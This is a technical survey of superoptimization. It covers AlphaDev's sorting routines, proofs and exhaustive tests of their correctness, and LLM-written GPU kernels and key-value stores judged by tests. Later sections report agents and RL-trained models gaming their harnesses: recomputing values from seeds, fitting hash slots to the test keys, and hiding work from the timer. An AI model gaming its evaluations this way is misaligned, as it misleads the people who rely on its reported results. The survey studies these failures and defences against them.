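The search first extends the programs that have reduced the inputs to the fewest distinct orderings. In its fastest setting, it also drops programs that leave more orderings than the best program one instruction shorter. This shortcut can discard some of the shortest solutions, so a result found in this setting doesn't prove that no shorter program exists.

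Ullrich and Hack compared their times on a notebook computer with those DeepMind had reported:

| Method | Sort 3 | Sort 4 | Sort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |
| AlphaDev-S, starting from a correct program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 345 minutes |

Reinforcement learning was therefore not necessary for finding these routines, but knowledge about sorting helped greatly. Ullrich and Hack also tried several general-purpose methods, including SMT solvers and the original STOKE. The best SMT method took 25 minutes to find a sort 3, STOKE never found a correct one from scratch, and none of these methods could produce a sort 4. AlphaDev's network had to learn some of what Ullrich and Hack wrote into their search by hand. For sort 5, AlphaDev and Ullrich and Hack's search each explored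 roughly six million programs.

With the risky shortcut turned off, Ullrich and Hack searched for two weeks for a sort 4 program one instruction shorter than AlphaDev's 28. They found none, which proves that 28 is the minimum with these instructions. The sorting network already in use was also 28 instructions long, so AlphaDev could not have shortened it. Nobody has proved a minimum for sort 5. Ullrich and Hack estimate it at about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, but AlphaDev's program has only 42.

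Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 shortest programs for sort 3. Most differ only in the order of their instructions or the registers they use. When they timed these programs on the test set, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's program took 6.7, and a handwritten C++ version took 6.6. Length is a good guide to speed for comparing branchless programs of different lengths, but it can't help choose among thousands of programs of the same length.

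The differences shrank when the routines ran inside a full quicksort, where the best program took 759 milliseconds and AlphaDev's took 787. Inside mergesort, one of Neri's programs was the fastest by a tiny margin. That program has the same instruction counts as the 15-instruction one, so it may have the same fault with negative numbers.

Switching to different instructions sped up sorting more than finding the best program with AlphaDev's instructions did. Processors have vector instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers, and a compare-and-swap with these takes three instructions instead of four. An ordinary sorting network written this way was faster than Ullrich and Hack's best conditional-move program for all three sizes. For sort 5, the network took 12.2 milliseconds and the conditional-move program took 14.8. Their search then found a version of the network that took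 10.7 milliseconds.

### From assembly to LLVM's library

The AlphaDev routines entered libc++, LLVM's C++ library, more than a year before DeepMind published its paper. Gelmi (2022), one of AlphaDev's developers, was already revising the patch, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (review D118029), on 24 January 2022. Reviewers could read in its description on LLVM's review site that the functions came from reinforcement learning. Klauser (2022), one of the reviewers, committed the patch on 8 April.

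The library is written in C++ and also has to run on other processors, such as ARM, so it couldn't use AlphaDev's assembly code directly. The researchers worked out what the assembly did and rewrote it in C++. For sort 5, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++. LLVM's version of sort 5 has three ordinary compare-and-swaps and three calls to a function that finishes sorting three numbers when two are already in order. Each call saves one instruction, which accounts for the drop from 46 instructions to 43.

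The compiled C++ may differ from the instructions AlphaDev wrote, so anyone relying on a check of AlphaDev's assembly is also trusting the rewriting into C++ and the compiler.

Mankowitz and colleagues compared the new library code with the old on three processors. Negative numbers mean that the new code took less time:

| Processor | Type of number | 5 numbers | 16 numbers | 262,144 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
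| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integer | −70.9% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake | 64-bit integer | −71.0% | −6.0% | −1.3% |
| Intel Skylake | Floating point | −71.1% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | 32-bit integer | −61.0% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8 | 64-bit integer | −59.1% | −4.3% | −0.5% |
| ARMv8 | Floating point | −59.2% | −3.8% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integer | −69.7% | −2.7% | No clear change |
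| AMD Zen 2 | 64-bit integer | −73.7% | −10.8% | −2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2 | Floating point | −78.6% | −9.7% | −0.8% |

The paper summarizes these results as gains of up to 70 percent for five numbers and roughly 1.7 percent for more than 250,000. The 1.7 percent figure is near the top of the range, and on Skylake the new code made most floating-point sorts of 16 or more numbers slightly slower. The gain shrinks on long lists because the library spends most of its time splitting them into smaller pieces, a step the patch didn't change.

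Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing branches, which the old library code used. The clearest evidence is sort 4, where AlphaDev's version is no shorter than the known sorting network but still cut the library's running time by 57 to 75 percent. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain to both the branchless code and the instruction that AlphaDev saved. An engineer could have achieved much of the same improvement by putting the standard networks into the library.

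Another patch from the same period, nilayvaish's *Modify std::sort* (2022), also avoided branches, but in the code that splits lists of numbers. It reported up to 50 percent better performance. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) promised that new algorithms "will transform the foundations of computing", which is a large claim for an improvement of one or two percent on long lists.

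LLVM's developers reorganized the sorting code in 2024, but the branchless routines were still in LLVM's source in May 2026. The library uses them where the data type and the comparison allow it, and otherwise uses the older code with branches.

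## Checking a sorting routine on every input that matters

STOKE and Souper use a solver to accept code, but AlphaDev had only tests. For the fixed sorting routines, those tests can amount to a proof because they can be an *exhaustive check*, which runs a candidate on every input or on a finite set that provably represents every input.

A sorting routine's output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. Ullrich and Hack write these two requirements as a formula. Without the second requirement, a program that overwrites every number with the first number would pass, because it turns 3, 1, 2 into 3, 3, 3, which is in ascending order.

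### Thirteen tests for three numbers

Suppose a routine only compares and copies numbers, and someone runs it on 40, −7, 40 and on 2, 1, 2. The first comparison has the same result in both runs, so the routine makes the same copies. The second comparison is then between numbers from the same positions and also has the same result, and so on to the end. If the routine turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2, it must turn 40, −7, 40 into −7, 40, 40.

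Both inputs have the same *order pattern*, which records which numbers are smaller, larger or equal, but not what they are. Three numbers have 13 order patterns:

| Different values | Order patterns |
|---|---|
| One | 111 |
| Two | 112, 121, 211, 122, 212, 221 |
| Three | 123, 132, 213, 231, 312, 321 |

A routine that sorts these 13 inputs sorts any three numbers. Four numbers have 75 patterns, five have 541, six have 4,683 and seven have 47,293. These counts, called the ordered Bell numbers, are the number of ways to divide the positions into groups of equal values and rank the groups. For each possible number of groups, the ways to divide the positions are multiplied by the ways to rank the groups, and the products are added. For three positions, this gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 13.

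The argument fails if the routine does anything else with the numbers. A routine that sorts correctly unless the first number is 1,000 passes all 13 tests. A routine that copies from a register it hasn't filled may also pass, if the register happens to hold the right number during the tests. AlphaDev's rules excluded such registers.

The comparisons must also use the order that the caller wants. Neri's 15-instruction program compares signed numbers as if they were unsigned. Tests on 1, 2 and 3 can't reveal this fault, because both kinds of comparison give the same result for positive numbers.

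Ullrich and Hack test only the patterns without ties, of which there are six for three numbers. They argue that this is enough because their programs contain no constants, but it isn't. Take a program that correctly puts three numbers into registers x, y and z, from smallest to largest, and add four instructions:

1. Copy x to a spare register.
2. Copy z to x.
3. Compare the spare register with y.
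4. If the spare register was less, copy it to x.

When the three numbers differ, the spare register is always less than y, so the last instruction corrects the error introduced by the second. But for the input 1, 1, 2, the compared values are equal, so the correction doesn't happen and the program returns 2, 1, 2. The 11-instruction program that Ullrich and Hack print as an example does sort ties correctly. For any of their other programs, seven more tests would show whether it does too.

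### The zero-one principle

Sorting networks need even fewer tests. By the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of numbers, so a network for three numbers needs only eight tests.

To see why, suppose a network puts 5 before 3 on some input. We can replace every number in that input that is at least 5 with 1 and every smaller number with 0, then run the network again. Each compare-and-swap puts the smaller of two numbers in one place and the larger in the other. Replacing the numbers before this step gives the same result as replacing them afterwards, because the replacement never reverses their order. The second run therefore puts a 1 where the first put 5 and a 0 where it put 3, so the 1 comes before the 0 and the network has failed to sort a sequence of zeros and ones.

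This proof relies on each comparison and its swap forming a single step. AlphaDev's code makes a comparison and then decides separately what to copy, and it may copy a number that wasn't part of the comparison. The following five instructions show how this can go wrong. They also start with three correctly sorted numbers in x, y and z:

1. Copy y to a spare register.
2. Compare x with y.
3. If x was less, copy z to the spare register.
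4. Compare y with z.
5. If y was less, copy the spare register to y.

If x equals y, the spare register still holds y, so the last instruction changes nothing. If y equals z, the last copy doesn't happen. The program therefore fails only when all three numbers differ. For example, it turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 3. It still passes all eight tests with zeros and ones, because three numbers chosen from two values always include a tie.

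Mankowitz and colleagues give an example of a 26-instruction program for sorting four numbers. It sorts all 16 sequences of zeros and ones, but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4.

### A zero-one principle for assembly code

Mankowitz and colleagues proved a version of the principle that applies to conditional moves. It covers programs that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, with a comparison before the first conditional move. A comparison sets a flag to "less", "equal" or "greater", and each conditional move copies its number only if the flag has certain values, such as "less" alone, or either "less" or "equal".

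The theorem adds a condition on the conditional moves. Suppose the latest comparison was between u and v, and the conditional move would copy p over q. If u and v differ, and a tie between them would have changed whether the copy happens, then p and q must both lie between u and v, inclusive. If this is true for every conditional move on every input, the zero-one principle applies to the program.

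The five added instructions break this condition at the third step. When the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the program compares 1 and 2 but copies 3.

The proof goes through the program one instruction at a time. It shows that replacing the numbers with zeros and ones before the run gives the same result as replacing them afterwards:

- A move copies the same place in both runs, and a comparison changes no numbers.
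- If the flag leads to the same decision in both runs, a conditional move does the same thing in both.
- The decisions can differ only if u and v were different numbers and the replacement made them equal. Everything between u and v then becomes the same digit, including p and q. Copying p over q therefore has the same effect as leaving q alone.

The rest follows as it did for sorting networks.

This theorem doesn't save any work by itself, because checking its condition on every input means running all the order patterns. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore proved that it is enough to check a stricter condition on inputs made only of zeros and ones. Whenever a comparison gives a tie, p and q must both equal the tied value.

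Suppose a program passes this test but breaks the original condition, for example by comparing 1 with 2 and then copying 3. If we replace 3 and anything larger with 1, and everything smaller with 0, the program compares two zeros and copies a 1, so it fails the test after all. This is why the five added instructions fail the test on 0, 0, 1.

An ordinary compare-and-swap always meets the stricter condition because it copies only the numbers it has just compared. AlphaDev's 17-instruction sort 3 meets it too. But the condition can reject correct programs, as sound checks usually do, so a search that enforces it may miss the shortest correct program.

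In return, the number of tests falls from 4,683 to 64 for six numbers, from 47,293 to 128 for seven, and from 545,835 to 256 for eight. Each count could fall by one more, because all zeros and all ones have the same order pattern. Running every order pattern had slowed AlphaDev's training considerably at six numbers, and Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new test let them reach eight with a similar amount of computation.

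The theorem doesn't cover the variable sorts, which contain jumps. Their tests have to include every order pattern for every permitted length. There are 1 + 3 + 13 = 17 patterns for lists of one to three numbers, and 633 for lists of one to five.

### The swap move

The instruction that AlphaDev saved in sort 3 shows why a test of the whole routine can succeed where a test of one part would fail. An ordinary network for three numbers first puts B and C in order. The rest of the network then takes A, B and C and computes three outputs. Mankowitz and colleagues describe AlphaDev's change, which they call the *swap move*, as follows:

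| Output | Ordinary network | With the swap move |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

The change is correct because B is at most C by this point, so leaving C out doesn't change the minimum.

Without the first step, the input 3, 2, 1 gives min(3, 2) = 2, then max(1, 2) = 2, then 3. The output is 2, 2, 3, which is missing the 1. With the first step, the input becomes 3, 1, 2 and the same formulas give 1, 2, 3.

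The table's two columns differ on three of the 13 order patterns: 221, 231 and 321. In all three, C is smaller than both other numbers, and the first compare-and-swap prevents these patterns from reaching this part of the routine. The swap move is therefore a valid replacement only under the precondition that they never occur here.

The 17-instruction program in the paper's supplement computes the second output differently, using B if A is at most B and min(A, C) otherwise. This gives the same result whenever B is at most C. Without the first step, the input 3, 2, 1 produces 2, 1, 3, which keeps all three numbers but doesn't sort them. Testing the finished routine can't distinguish the two versions, and doesn't need to, because the first step rules out the inputs on which they differ.

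AlphaDev found a similar saving in part of a network for eight numbers, which Mankowitz and colleagues call the *copy move*. It replaces max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). This is correct because earlier steps ensure that D is at least min(A, C). If that part of the network received 3, 1, 4, 2, which breaks that condition, it would return 1, 3, 4, 3 and lose the 2.

### Eighty tests for a decoder

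Mankowitz and colleagues also used AlphaDev on VarInt, a way of storing whole numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. VarInt puts seven bits of a number in each byte, starting with the lowest seven. The remaining bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes two bytes, 172 and 2. To decode them, a program subtracts 128 from the first byte to remove the remaining bit, leaving 44, then adds 2 × 128 to get 300.

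Programs usually need one instruction to test the extra bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's code does both with one instruction that adds a negative number. For the first byte, it adds −128, which clears the bit if it was 1 and sets a flag that later instructions can use. The decoder is about three times as fast as the human benchmark on inputs that hold a single value.

AlphaDev's reward for correctness was based on 80 inputs that Mankowitz and colleagues chose to cover common uses. These tests are weaker evidence of correctness than the 13 patterns for sort 3. A decoder does arithmetic on its input, so a correct answer for 300 doesn't guarantee one for 301. A decoder that ignored the fifth byte would be correct for every number below 268,435,456, so even thousands of tests with smaller numbers would miss the fault.

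The 80 tests give good reason to think that the decoder works on ordinary messages and is worth checking further, but they don't justify putting it into a library that reads data from strangers, who can send any bytes. Five bytes have about 1.1 trillion possible values, and trying all of them at a billion tests a second would take about 18 minutes. A solver could also compare the decoder with the existing one, since AlphaDev's version has no branches and is shorter than the 31-instruction benchmark.

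Mankowitz and colleagues did generate an exhaustive set of inputs and outputs for a programming competition problem in the same paper, so two results from the same system can rest on very different evidence.

### Running the published programs

DeepMind published a test file with nine of AlphaDev's routines: the fixed sorts for three to eight numbers and the variable sorts for up to three, four and five. Anyone with a Linux computer and the Clang compiler can build the file and test whether the routines sort correctly.

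Such a test runs the actual instructions on a processor, so it doesn't require trusting a solver or formulas that describe each instruction. But the result applies only to the instructions tested, not to LLVM's C++ version or anyone else's translation. For example, Justine (2023), who maintains a C library, translated sort 3 into real assembly from the simplified notation DeepMind had published.

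A test that checks only the sorted numbers can also miss damage elsewhere. In the supplement to the paper, each routine is a block of assembly inside a C++ function, followed by a list of the registers that the block overwrites. The compiler uses this list to avoid keeping other values in those registers while the block runs. The list for the 28-instruction sort 4 omits r10, although the routine writes to it several times.

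The omission may never cause trouble, because an ordinary function call is allowed to overwrite r10. But if the compiler copies the function's body into a larger function, it may keep another value in r10, which the routine would then overwrite. The routine could pass all 75 tests and still break the program around it. In equivalence-checking terms, r10 may be a live output that the tests never compare.

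### Records, NaN and unusual comparisons

The 13 patterns are enough for whole numbers because equal numbers are interchangeable. They stop being interchangeable when each number is the key of a record, such as the price of a product, and the program has to move the records.

The 28-instruction sort 4 returns 1, 2, 2, 3 correctly, but both 2s in the output are copies of the third input. Losing the second input doesn't matter here because the two were equal. If someone reused the same comparisons and moves to sort products by price, the output would contain one of the two equally priced products twice and omit the other, and a test that checked only the prices would still pass.

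A routine may keep every record but change the order of records with equal keys. Some callers depend on that order. For example, a program that sorts products by date and then by price may rely on products with the same price staying in date order. A programmer can test for both lost and reordered records by attaching a different label to each record and checking the labels in the output.

Floating-point numbers have this problem built in, because −0 and +0 compare as equal but a program can tell them apart. JavaScript requires typed arrays to sort −0 before +0. Mozilla tests this by sorting every permutation of arrays that contain both zeros and NaN ("not a number"), which must come last.

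NaN is harder to handle because every less-than comparison involving it is false, so it can't be placed in an order pattern. For this reason, the test data for Go's sorting library includes two NaNs among the ordinary numbers and infinities (Go Authors, 2009).

The swap move can even lose a number when NaN is present. Suppose someone rewrites AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for floating-point numbers, using only "less than" tests, and runs it on 2, NaN, 1:

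1. Is 1 less than NaN? No, so the program treats NaN as the smaller of the two.
2. Is 1 less than 2? Yes, so 2 becomes the third output and 1 is the provisional second output.
3. Is NaN less than 2? No, so 2 becomes the first output and NaN replaces 1 as the second.

The program returns 2, NaN, 2. An ordinary sorting network might put NaN in the wrong place, but it would keep all three values, because each of its steps either swaps two values or leaves them alone. The swap move relies on the first step having put B and C in order, which is impossible here.

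A comparison function that contradicts itself can cause the same failure. For example, it might rank rock below paper, paper below scissors and scissors below rock. The C++ standard sort requires a consistent order, and its behaviour is undefined if the caller breaks this rule, so a replacement that loses a value in that case is still a valid refinement.

Comparison functions can also have side effects. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) includes one that counts its own calls and assigns values during the sort. All values start as infinite. When the function compares two that are still infinite, it gives the first one the next whole number and returns that it is smaller. Two correct sorting routines that compare elements in different orders can therefore end with different counts and values.

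## Language-model optimizers judged by tests alone

STOKE, Souper and AlphaDev mostly searched for programs of a few dozen instructions at most. A language model can propose a different algorithm or rewrite part of a large application. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) gave language models measurements of where each program spent its time and a catalogue of 43 optimization patterns. On five Java applications, this improved response times by a factor of 1.54 on average, compared with 1.01 for compiler optimizations. The largest gain, a factor of 3.62 for the biology library BioJava, came from running work in parallel.

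Solvers often can't check changes like this. Parallel code may behave differently depending on which part finishes first, and a large program calls libraries and reads files that the solver has no formulas for. Alive2 gave no verdict on about three-quarters of LLVM's own changes to real programs. Most language-model optimizers have therefore gone back to Massalin's method of accepting code that passes tests, as AlphaDev did with 80 inputs for VarInt.

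### How KernelBench judges a GPU kernel

Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, short programs that run on a graphics processor. A kernel usually carries out one step of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, has 250 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole networks. Each task is to write a faster replacement for a reference program written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks.

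Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe the usual check. The test program, or *harness*, generates five random inputs of one fixed shape, meaning that the numbers of rows and columns never change. It runs the reference and the candidate on each input and accepts the candidate if every number in its output satisfies:

|candidate − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

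The harness also times both programs to calculate the speedup.

The check needs a tolerance because floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from PyTorch, so requiring exact equality would reject many good kernels.

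But a fixed tolerance of 0.01 lets a kernel that returns only zeros pass when the right answers all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports several KernelBench tasks like this. One is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. On a list with thousands of entries, nearly all of these fractions are below 0.01.

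### Wrong answers on untested inputs

Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 kernels from a public collection produced for a system called Dr. Kernel. That system's harness had recorded a speedup for each one, which they took as evidence that it had accepted the kernel. They then tried inputs that the usual check leaves out, such as extreme values, other shapes and lower-precision numbers. These are some of the results:

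| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on NaN and infinity as the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Give the right values on varied inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep running totals in 32-bit precision | 352 | 13.8% |
| Give the same output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

Overall, 62.1 percent of the kernels failed at least one test. Shah and Shrestha's best-known figure, 39.5 percent, includes only the 1,043 kernels with faults that would be failures at any error tolerance, such as crashing or giving different answers on repeated runs.

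Most of these 1,043 kernels failed because they replaced NaN or infinity with an ordinary number. This mistake is easy to make with ReLU, a common neural-network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A kernel might return x if x > 0 and otherwise return 0. That is correct for every ordinary number, but NaN > 0 is false, so the kernel returns 0 for NaN, while PyTorch's version returns NaN.

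Without the test for NaN and infinity, the 39.5 percent falls to 8.7 percent. How much these extra failures matter depends on the caller. NaN often means that a calculation has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides it lets a training run continue with bad data. But if the caller guarantees that NaN and infinity never occur, the same kernel may be a correct replacement. Shah and Shrestha count these failures because each kernel is supposed to replace a PyTorch module in any program that uses that module.

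They also ran their own version of KernelBench's check on all the kernels. It accepted 2,472, of which 1,487 failed the audit. Only 14 kernels passed the audit but failed KernelBench's check. When the tolerance for 32-bit numbers was reduced to 0.0001, the check still accepted 1,263 kernels that failed the audit, so most of the disagreement came from what the check tested rather than how strict it was.

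The failure rate also varies between collections. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. All failed the tests with lower-precision numbers because they supported only 32-bit numbers. On the other tests, 43 kernels (20.2 percent) failed, mostly because they didn't work on inputs of other shapes. Only one gave wrong values on varied inputs.

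### Faults in the harness

Testing on more inputs doesn't help if the harness lets the candidate program avoid the task. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* with Jitskit, in which language-model agents write an entire key-value store for a particular machine and workload. A key-value store saves data under keys and returns it on request. The agents in these experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

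After about 12 rounds without progress, one key-value store suddenly became six times as fast. A reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to read stored data. The benchmark had generated each value from its key and a 16-byte seed, so the store kept only the seed and recomputed each value when the harness read it.

In Liu and colleagues' usual workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB. The seeds take up 4 GB, so they fit into memory much more easily. The store recomputed every value correctly from its seed, so it would have passed any number of further tests of the same kind. But it would have been useless for real data such as photographs, which nobody can regenerate from a seed.

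Another store relied on the keys in a recorded workload from Meta being closely packed whole numbers. A store normally uses a hash function to spread keys over its slots, but this one used the last few bits of each key as the slot number, with just enough slots for the keys in the test. With eight slots, for example, keys 3 and 11 both go to slot 3 because their last three bits are the same. The store couldn't handle such collisions, so it could return the wrong data once the keys changed.

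Liu and colleagues point out that this would be a legitimate optimization if the specification guaranteed closely packed keys. But nobody had stated that precondition, and the store didn't check it.

GPU harnesses have similar gaps. One matrix-multiplication kernel in Shah and Shrestha's audit wrote every result to the same memory. A harness that finishes checking one result before running the kernel again won't detect this. But a program that multiplies two pairs of matrices and then adds the products would add the second product to itself, because the second has overwritten the first. Reusing the memory also accounts for the kernel's recorded speedup, which was roughly fourfold.

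### False timing and slow references

A kernel can give the right answers and still have a false speedup. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by reinforcement learning, with speed as the reward. During training, the model started to write code that created extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work for the GPU. KernelBench didn't time the work in these queues, so it reported an 18-fold speedup although the computation was no faster.

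Other programs postpone work until the timer has stopped. Shah and Shrestha mention kernels that return a result before computing it and compute it only when something reads it. Liu and colleagues saw the same trick when they gave their key-value task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the rest of Jitskit. One of the stores it wrote delayed updating its index until the harness was checking the answers, a step the harness didn't time.

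Accurate timing can also mislead if the reference is needlessly slow. Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI used language models to translate 200 KernelBench tasks into CUDA and then improve the kernels over several rounds. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded flawed tasks. They list more than 80 such tasks, most of them because a language model had judged the reference inefficient.

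One excluded task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. If the diagonal contains 2 and 3, the multiplication doubles the other matrix's first row and triples its second. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and does a full matrix multiplication. For a diagonal of length N and a matrix with M columns, this takes about N²M multiplications, while scaling the rows takes NM. Sakana's kernel scales the rows and is 51 times as fast.

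Lange and colleagues list this kernel as an example of cheating, while Li and colleagues present CUDA-L1's version, with a speedup of 64, as a success. It is a success by a superoptimizer's standard, because the two programs compute the same thing and the faster one does far less work. But a competent programmer would never have written the slow version, so the speedup is weak evidence of what the system could do for real code.

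In another excluded task, the reference applies softmax to a single number. Softmax outputs sum to 1, so the single output is always 1. Sakana's kernel skipped the preceding calculations and used 1 directly, for a speedup of 124. This is also correct for all ordinary numbers, and the kernel would have passed a proof of equivalence under that precondition. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is therefore good evidence that KernelBench exaggerated speedups, but it doesn't show that the excluded kernels were wrong.

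Flawed tasks may also have raised CUDA-L1's published results. Its speedup over all 250 tasks averaged 3.12x, but the median was 1.42x and the highest was 120x.

### Why searching makes a weak test worse

All of these systems are prone to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. This can happen simply because the system tries many candidates and keeps the fastest one that passes, even if none of them was a deliberate attempt to cheat.

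Suppose one candidate in a thousand is wrong, passes the tests and is faster than every correct candidate. Someone who writes a single kernel has a 0.1 percent chance of producing such a program. With the same tests, a search that tries 1,000 independent candidates and keeps the fastest one that passes has a 63 percent chance of ending up with one, and over 99 percent with 5,000 candidates.

Wrong programs are also especially likely to be the fastest, because leaving out necessary work saves time. Examples include a store that doesn't store its values and a kernel that ignores NaN. Programmers who write code by hand make mistakes too, but a typical mistake doesn't make the program faster, and these programmers don't choose among thousands of versions by speed alone.

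Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because a trick that earns a high reward on one task can spread to others. CUDA-L1 also puts earlier high-scoring programs into later prompts as examples. The danger is greater if the model can see the test inputs, since it can then write code that recognizes them and returns stored answers, as Ye and colleagues point out.

STOKE's search was under the same pressure, but its solver could reject a wrong program that had passed every test. When tests are the only check, someone has to notice the error. The reviewer looked at Jitskit's code because a sixfold gain was surprising, but a false gain of 5 percent might have gone unnoticed.

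### What stronger tests catch

The simplest improvement is to test more inputs. Li and colleagues found five inputs insufficient for CUDA-L1 and used 1,000. If a fault affects 1 percent of random inputs, five tests miss it 95 percent of the time, but 1,000 tests miss it about once in 23,000 tries. Testing more inputs doesn't help with a fault that appears only at an input shape the harness never generates.

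Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, that varies the shapes and the network's starting weights. It also tests the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust the network. Their best forward-pass kernels were still up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. At shapes the search hadn't used, some of the gains shrank for two simple tasks but remained for a more complex one.

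They also used language models to screen kernels before running them. After tuning, these models were right about numerical errors 73 percent of the time. That is far too unreliable for final acceptance, but the models only chose which kernels to test on a GPU. In the forward pass, the share of valid kernels among those tested rose from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. Like PrediPrune's neural network, the screening saved time but did not replace the later check.

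For Jitskit, Liu and colleagues recommend shuffling the keys differently on each run and putting hidden random data into the stored values so that a store can't recompute them. Jitskit also has an auditor, another language-model agent, that reads the code every few rounds. If it finds a trick, it writes a new test that all later candidates must pass. This resembles STOKE's use of counterexamples, but the auditor, unlike a sound check, may let a wrong program through.

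With these defences, Jitskit produced stores for 18 specifications. All passed the tests and were faster than the best existing system in the comparison, by up to 4.6 times. On recorded workloads from three companies, the gains over Microsoft's FASTER store were 7 to 40 percent. The tests checked up to about a billion reads in one run and included recovery from crashes. Liu and colleagues say that passing the tests doesn't prove a store is ready for use, because the store may break a requirement nobody wrote down.

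Differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, can also find cases that people leave out. Ye and colleagues had agents generate such tests while translating existing programs into another language, by looking for inputs on which different translations disagreed. To evaluate the tests, the researchers planted 36 faults in nine of the original programs. The generated tests caught 28, while the tests from an existing benchmark caught 17.

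The two sets together caught 29 faults and missed seven. The researchers had planted the faults after the tests were finished. A search that optimizes against the same tests would instead keep producing new faults and discard those the tests catch, so the remaining ones could be harder to find.

### The cost of a stricter check

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks the code, the result and the timing separately. A kernel must give the right output and do its own work where the task requires it, and the timer must cover all of that work. To find out whether a kernel relies on a forbidden library routine, KernelAudit replaces the routine's output with random noise. If the kernel's final answer changes, the kernel was using that output.

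The researchers used KernelAudit to assess six existing checks on 716 kernels. Of the kernels that each check accepted and KernelAudit could decide, 52 to 67 percent failed KernelAudit, depending on the check. The researchers had constructed some of the kernels for the study, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary machine-written kernels. A kernel that fails for calling a forbidden library may also give correct answers.

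The six checks had the opposite fault as well. They rejected between 5 and 12 percent of the kernels that KernelAudit passed.

A separate experiment shows the cost of being stricter. For each of 232 tasks, the researchers tried to select a kernel that was safe to use:

| | Tasks with a selected kernel | Unsafe kernels among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing checks | 40.1–90.5% | 15.1–40.5% |
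| KernelAudit | 26.7% | 1.6–3.2% |

KernelAudit selected only 62 kernels, of which 60 were independently labeled clean, one was labeled unsafe, and one had no label. The stricter check may well be worthwhile for someone who can keep using the reference, because they lose only speed when it rejects a good kernel. But Li and colleagues take a pass to mean that KernelAudit found no violation in what it examined, not as proof that the kernel is correct.

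### AlphaEvolve and exact evaluators

An automatic evaluator can be rigorous. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and good programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can check such a formula exactly by expanding it and comparing every term with the definition of matrix multiplication, and the check is just as reliable when the search tries more candidates.

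AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips by removing unnecessary bits. Besides scoring well, the new design had to pass verification that it still did the same job, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Engineers have good reason to demand more evidence for a circuit than for a GPU kernel, because they can't fix a faulty circuit with a software update once the chip is in use.

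## Language-model optimizers judged by solvers and proofs

Developers who say their language-model optimizer verifies its output may mean anything from a few test runs to a proof that covers every input. Their published success rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators.

### AsmEvo: running both kernels

*AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer from the chipmaker AMD that works on compiled GPU kernels whose source code may no longer be available. The compiled kernel is the reference. AsmEvo turns it back into editable assembly code, and a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the experiments) proposes changes.

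Liu and colleagues call their check "functional equivalence verification". AsmEvo runs the original and the candidate on the same inputs, three times over, and accepts the candidate if it meets these conditions every time:

- The cosine similarity of the two outputs is at least 0.9999. This measure is 1 when one list of numbers is an exact positive multiple of the other.
- No floating-point number differs by more than 0.001.
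- Whole numbers match exactly.
- The candidate hasn't written outside its own memory.

The first condition rules out a kernel that returns only zeros, which KernelBench's tolerance sometimes accepts. But if the correct output is 10,000 values of 0.0001 each, a candidate that returns zero for one of them still passes, because the difference is only 0.0001 and the cosine similarity is 0.99995.

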